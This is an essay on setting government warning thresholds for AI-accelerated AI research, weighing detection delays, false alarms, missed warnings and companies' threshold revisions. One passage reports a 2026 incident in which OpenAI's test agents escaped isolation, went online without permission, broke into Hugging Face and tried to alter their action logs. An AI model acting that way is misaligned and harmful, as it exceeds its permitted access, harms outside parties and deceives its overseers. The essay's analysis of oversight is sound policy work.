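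If the first step of such a rule had taken effect in March 2026, when the best time horizon had passed a working day, an eleven-week study would have ended around early June. Its result would probably have been unclear, because Mythos Preview could still have been a single jump. But evaluators who stayed and updated their estimate would have had the figures for Anthropic's July 15 models, from which METR later calculated a speedup of 1.97 on one indicator. With the threshold at 1.5, a warning could have reached the government in August instead of November.

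Requiring confirmation could make the warning come too late if the acceleration is very fast or the evidence stays unclear, so the rule needs a deadline. If evaluators couldn't show within four months that progress was below 1.5 times its old rate, the warning would go out anyway. The deadline would also remove a company's incentive to supply its data slowly.

Anthropic's policy avoids some of the delay by letting the company count a threshold as crossed based on what it expects. In a filing on November 10, days after stating that it "may imminently meet" its threshold, the company said it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing,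 the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model didn't meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's direction.

A forecast can set off a trigger before the acceleration shows up in a released model, but outsiders can't check it the way they can check a test score. A company that wanted to avoid a warning could forecast slower progress. A regulator could reduce this problem by having companies file their forecasts for each new model in advance, then comparing the forecasts with the results. A company that kept predicting too little progress would lose the right to rely on its own forecasts.

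### Safety margins

With any measure taken at intervals, AI can pass the level a government worries about between two measurements. The trigger should therefore sit below that level by at least the progress expected before the next result arrives. For a quantity that grows exponentially, such as the time horizon,

trigger level = level of concern / 2^(delay / doubling time)

The delay is the time between measurements plus the time needed to report a result.

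Suppose a government is concerned about models reaching a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of work. Evaluators test the best models every three months and report a month later, so four months pass between one test and the report on the next. Anthropic estimates that the time horizon also doubles about every four months, which puts the trigger at 80 hours. If the best model scored 79 hours, the government would not receive a warning, and the best models could reach nearly 160 hours by the time it saw the next result.

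That margin is too small if progress speeds up between the tests, which is what the trigger is meant to detect. If the doubling time fell to two months, the horizon would double twice during the delay, so the trigger would have to be set at 40 hours. A government should not count on a slowdown either. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the roughly tenfold annual growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but in November 2026 horizons were still growing about that fast.

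A 40-hour trigger would already be close to going off, since the best public models of November 2026 could finish about a week of work. With faster measurement, such as monthly tests with results a week later, the government could set the trigger higher, at about 100 hours, and still be protected against a two-month doubling time.

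## False alarms and missed warnings

Setting a trigger lower gives a government more time to respond but produces more false alarms. How low to set it depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed warning.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that rapid acceleration is coming. C is the cost of a false alarm, and L is the loss that a timely warning avoids, after subtracting the cost of responding. If the government warns, it pays C whenever no acceleration follows, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it says nothing, it loses L whenever an acceleration does follow, so the expected cost is p × L. Warning is the better choice when

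p > C / (C + L)

If L is twenty times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A government that followed the rule would warn at a probability of 6%, knowing that 94% of such warnings would be false alarms.

Both C and L depend on what action the warning triggers. Monthly reports to a regulator take up some of a company's staff time, while a halt to training could mean losing a product. The invented figures below, in arbitrary units, show how far apart the lines can be.

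| Response to the warning | Cost if false (C) | Loss avoided if real (L) | Line, compared with doing nothing | Line, compared with the response above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly reports | 1 | 50 | 2% | – |
| Limits on automated research | 50 | 450 | 10% | 11% |
| A halt to training | 400 | 600 | 40% | 70% |

The last column matters because a government usually has options between a halt and doing nothing. A halt avoids 150 more units of harm than limits do if the acceleration is real, but causes 350 more if it isn't, so it is the better choice only when the probability of real acceleration is above 350/500, or 70%. On these figures, a trigger for disclosure could be set at a probability 35 times lower than a trigger for halting training.

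L, the harm that a response avoids, also shrinks as time runs out. A warning that arrives a month before progress becomes dangerously fast avoids less harm than one that arrives a year before. As L falls, the probability of danger needed to justify a response rises. A government that waits for near-certainty may therefore act too late for the response to be worth its cost.

### How often a warning would be right

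Suppose, for illustration, that rapid acceleration has a 10% chance of beginning each year, close to the yearly rate implied by Erdil's 20% chance of an explosion before 2029. Suppose also that a trigger catches 80% of accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 100 years, acceleration would begin in ten, and the trigger would catch eight of them. It would also give nine false alarms in the other 90 years, so eight of its 17 warnings, or 47%, would be correct.

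The trigger would not fire in the remaining 83 years, but an acceleration would occur in two of them. A warning raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to 47%, and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 2.4%. On the invented figures in the table, a warning would justify limits on automated research but not a halt, which would need further evidence. Monthly reports would be worth requiring even without a warning, because 2.4% is still above their 2% threshold. A trigger is useful only for responses whose threshold falls between the probabilities with and without a warning.

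Real warning systems can give more false alarms than correct warnings. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* compared ways of anticipating COVID-19 outbreaks in US counties. The simplest method gave 617 false alarms, about 1.7 times the number of outbreaks, and roughly 63% of its warnings were false. A method that combined several sources of data gave 110.

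Repeating a test makes false alarms more common. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 46% of quiet years would have at least one (1 − 0.95¹²). In the same 100 years, that is about 41 of the 90 quiet years. Even if the monthly check caught all ten accelerations, fewer than one in five of the years with a warning would contain an acceleration.

A regulator that checked five companies every month would run 60 checks a year and get at least one false alarm in 95% of quiet years. The 95% figure assumes that errors are independent. Monthly tests of the same model would probably have similar errors, so the false alarms would be concentrated in fewer years.

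To keep the yearly rate at 5% for one company, each monthly check could have a false-alarm rate of only about 0.4%. Raising the threshold enough to achieve that would miss more real cases. The regulator could instead repeat the test with new tasks whenever the first result crossed the threshold, and warn only if the second did too. If the two tests' errors were independent, the chance of a false alarm would fall to 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year. But if each test caught 80% of real cases, the pair would catch only 64%, and retesting would not correct a flaw common to both sets of tasks.

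### What a false alarm could cost

The greatest harm from a mistaken halt may be delay. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, warn against slowing AI without good reason because more advanced systems could bring faster economic growth and cures for diseases. Suppose better AI would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year. If a needless 90-day halt delayed the treatment by the full 90 days, about 25,000 more people would die.

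The actual delay could be much shorter, since clinical trials and manufacturing also take time and not all of that work depends on the newest model. Fist and colleagues also propose limiting what is lost by moving chips and staff to other work, such as running existing models for customers, building medical applications and improving safety. They add that deliberately paced automated research might still improve AI much faster than it improves today.

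A company that pauses alone can also fall behind its rivals. Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Chan and colleagues cite research that puts openly released models about four months behind the best closed ones, so a 90-day pause by the leaders could close most of that gap. A government can reduce this risk by applying the same rule to every company in its territory, but it can't bind foreign competitors without an agreement.

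Officials could also misuse emergency powers they gain after a false alarm. Fist and colleagues advise against creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. This risk is easy to underestimate because the powers can outlast the alarm. A legislature may take years to withdraw them, even though a company can restart its training run within days.

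Chan and colleagues worry that if one state seemed about to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or take preemptive action. A public warning might provoke the same reaction even if it was mistaken, which is a reason to send the first warning confidentially to a named public body and decide separately whether to publish it.

### What a missed warning could cost

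The most serious loss would be human control over AI systems. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to find problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also corrupt the training of its successors.

A 2026 incident gives some evidence of how oversight can fail. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. The agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. OpenAI could still investigate and change its safeguards afterward. If its models had been improving ten times as fast, it would have had far less time to do so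 before stronger ones arrived. The incident makes losses from failed oversight more credible but doesn't show how large they would be.

An acceleration could also weaken checks on power. Courts, legislatures and rival companies can restrain a powerful organization only while it can't vastly outthink them. Fist and colleagues point out that a growing gap could open between the models a company uses internally and those available to everyone else. A company with a large enough lead might gain great economic power, or an advantage in hacking and persuasion. A missed warning would leave the public unaware of the gap while it was still small enough to close.

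Some defenses also take longer to build than the threats they counter. In an example from Chan and colleagues, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Legal safeguards can also take years.

A government that misses the warning could still overreact later. Fist and colleagues expect that if serious harm caught a government unprepared, public pressure could lead to hurried measures, and they give a proposed ban on AI data centers as an example. Such a ban would slow dangerous research, but it would also stop people from using new computing power for anything else.

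None of these losses is certain. Chan and colleagues note that AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it becomes superhuman generally, which would leave more time to respond, and that AI could speed up safety work. These possibilities lower the expected value of L, but the worst cases remain possible.

### Whether people stop listening

A false alarm can also make people less likely to respond to the next warning, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence because they are frequent and their outcomes are public. In a 2009 study described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, the economist Dan Sutter and a colleague compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the United States with different shares of false warnings, controlling for other influences.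 When that share was one standard deviation higher, they expected 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

This is a large effect, but false alarms were not assigned at random, and areas where storms are hard to predict may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there. A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed residents of the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. Neither the actual false-alarm rate nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate were not correlated with the actual rate in their county.

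The two results could both be right, because one study counted casualties and the other asked people what they do. But Lim and colleagues' finding is less reassuring for an AI trigger than for tornado warnings. Residents may not know how often their county's warnings are wrong, whereas the few officials who receive AI warnings would remember every false one.

Those officials may have more in common with people who operate alarm systems at work. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, so most of the alarms are false. Operators can come to trust the alarms less and respond more slowly. Even here the evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored road-hazard warnings whether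 or not they were reliable. Some earlier simulator studies found that people complied less when false alarms were more common, but others found little difference.

How a government words its warnings may matter as much as how often they are wrong. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that observers later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption never came, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia, Ontake in Japan and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. It suggests that people lose confidence fastest when they see each alert as a failed prediction, and recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. An AI warning could likewise state a probability. "We put the chance of rapid acceleration this year at 15%" remains reasonable if nothing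 happens, provided that acceleration follows about 15% of such warnings over time. There would be few chances to check this, though, so officials would have to trust the reasoning behind the number.

### Why a company would wait longer than a government

A company can accept all the evidence and still want a higher line, because it bears most of the cost of a false alarm but only a small part of the harm from a missed warning. Suppose C is 1 and L is 20 for society as a whole, which gives the 5% line. If the company bears 0.8 of the cost and 1 of the 20 units of loss, its own line is 0.8/1.8, or 44%. Losing sales to a rival during a pause would raise the company's line further, although for society those lost sales are mostly a transfer between companies.

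Anthropic's policy shows how much a company's willingness to act can depend on its rivals. The company separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to doing the latter on its own. If it clearly leads in highly capable models, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has yet to match them. In both cases, it would give up less by pausing than it would in a close race with careless rivals.

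In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR policy director Painter (2025) thought it quite likely that developers would feel pressure to break their own red lines because someone else was breaking theirs. Painter described an escape clause from early proposals for such policies. A developer that thinks stopping would make matters worse may continue, but it must tell the authorities that the overall risk is now intolerably high and call for state intervention.

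A similar clause would suit a warning trigger. Although competition may justify a company's refusal to halt alone, it is a poor reason not to notify a government, since a confidential notice gives a rival almost nothing. Painter also warned governments not to be too influenced by what companies had promised voluntarily, because the law can require more.

Government officials will set the trigger too low if they expect more blame for a missed disaster than for a needless alert, and may set it too high if they see a fast-moving company as a national asset. Publishing the assumed values of C and L before the trigger takes effect would make either bias easier to notice.

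### Revising a threshold without moving it out of reach

Some thresholds need to change because tests become obsolete and definitions turn out to have gaps, but it is hard to tell a needed correction from a convenient one. Anthropic's July 8, 2026 revision of its threshold for automated research illustrates both.

Anthropic decided that AI progress would not count as crossing the threshold if it stayed at a constant rate, or even slowed, but would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Suppose an index of capabilities keeps rising by 10 points a year, but would rise by only 5 without AI because good ideas are getting harder to find. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the index rises no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that the forces offsetting AI's contribution could continue, so progress might well stay on its trend instead of accelerating.

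The reasoning is sound for a threshold meant to detect the start of an acceleration, and Anthropic admitted when it published the change that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." But the timing invites suspicion, because the new wording took effect a week before July 15, the date covered by the risk report in which Anthropic said it had not yet crossed the threshold. In its April revision, Anthropic had also chosen the more demanding of two possible readings.

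Another revision is harder to defend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build them. Since May it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The August report acknowledged that Anthropic's models might give such people significant help, but found that they did not meet the new threshold. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is worried about. That may be true, but the models might have met the old threshold.

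A company can also leave a threshold alone and change what happens when AI crosses it. Anthropic's 2024 policy still included a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment with planned measures, recommendations for the industry and conditional promises. The forum post *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal view of the rewrite, predicted that some people would be upset. It also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

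Mowshowitz wants companies to honor a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, and to make some real sacrifices to do so. He would still let them loosen rules on good evidence, because a company that could never loosen a rule would avoid making strict ones. He would set a much higher bar for changes prompted by an event that is about to happen.

A law could let changes that make the trigger easier to set off take effect immediately, but delay changes that make it harder by six months. During the delay, a crossing under the old wording would still require a warning. The regulator would have to publish its reasons and show how recent models score under both wordings. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but lets a new version take effect on the day the company publishes it. With a six-month delay,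 Anthropic would have had to judge its July models by the earlier wording too, and readers could have seen whether the change affected the result.

A six-month wait before threshold changes take effect would sometimes keep a bad threshold in force and cause a false alarm. If the trigger leads only to disclosure, six months of unnecessary reports is a small burden to accept for stopping a company or an official from changing the threshold just before AI reaches it. A trigger for halting training might need a faster route for urgent corrections, such as approval by an independent panel.

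### If nobody can estimate the loss

The rule seems to require a value for L, which nobody knows. No intelligence explosion has happened, and estimates of the harm range from almost nothing to human extinction. If L were a million times C, the threshold for warning would fall to a probability of about one in a million, and a government following the rule would warn all the time.

Any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed warning and the harm of a false alarm, even if nobody writes it down. A government that waits until rapid acceleration is more likely than not treats a missed warning as no worse than a false alarm. One that waits for a probability of 20% treats a missed warning as four times as bad. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, hopes that such thresholds will eventually rest on extensive public analysis of the threats, the possible countermeasures and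 how to weigh costs and benefits. Until then, officials can at least state the ratio they are using so that others can challenge it.

They also don't need a precise figure. After a warning that is right 47% of the time, a response is worthwhile if L is more than about 1.1 times C. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously would agree that monthly reports meet this condition. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a halt to training does, so the uncertainty remains a serious objection in that case.

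Fist and colleagues offer a way to act without settling the question, which is to favor measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. Better cybersecurity, for example, would also be useful against human hackers. When C is close to zero, the size of L hardly matters, and a government may not need a trigger.

Extreme values of L don't justify extreme responses either, because C can also be very large. If a mistaken emergency let one government or company entrench itself permanently, the harm might be as hard to reverse as some harms from a missed warning. Any comparison of L and C therefore has to include the worst outcomes of both errors.

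People who think dangerous capabilities are far off still have good reason to care about the false-alarm rate and about what each warning sets off. Painter argues that they shouldn't object to conditional rules, because nothing happens unless the capabilities appear, but this is true only if the test is perfect. With the monthly check described above, they could be right about AI and still face a needless intervention in nearly half of all quiet years.
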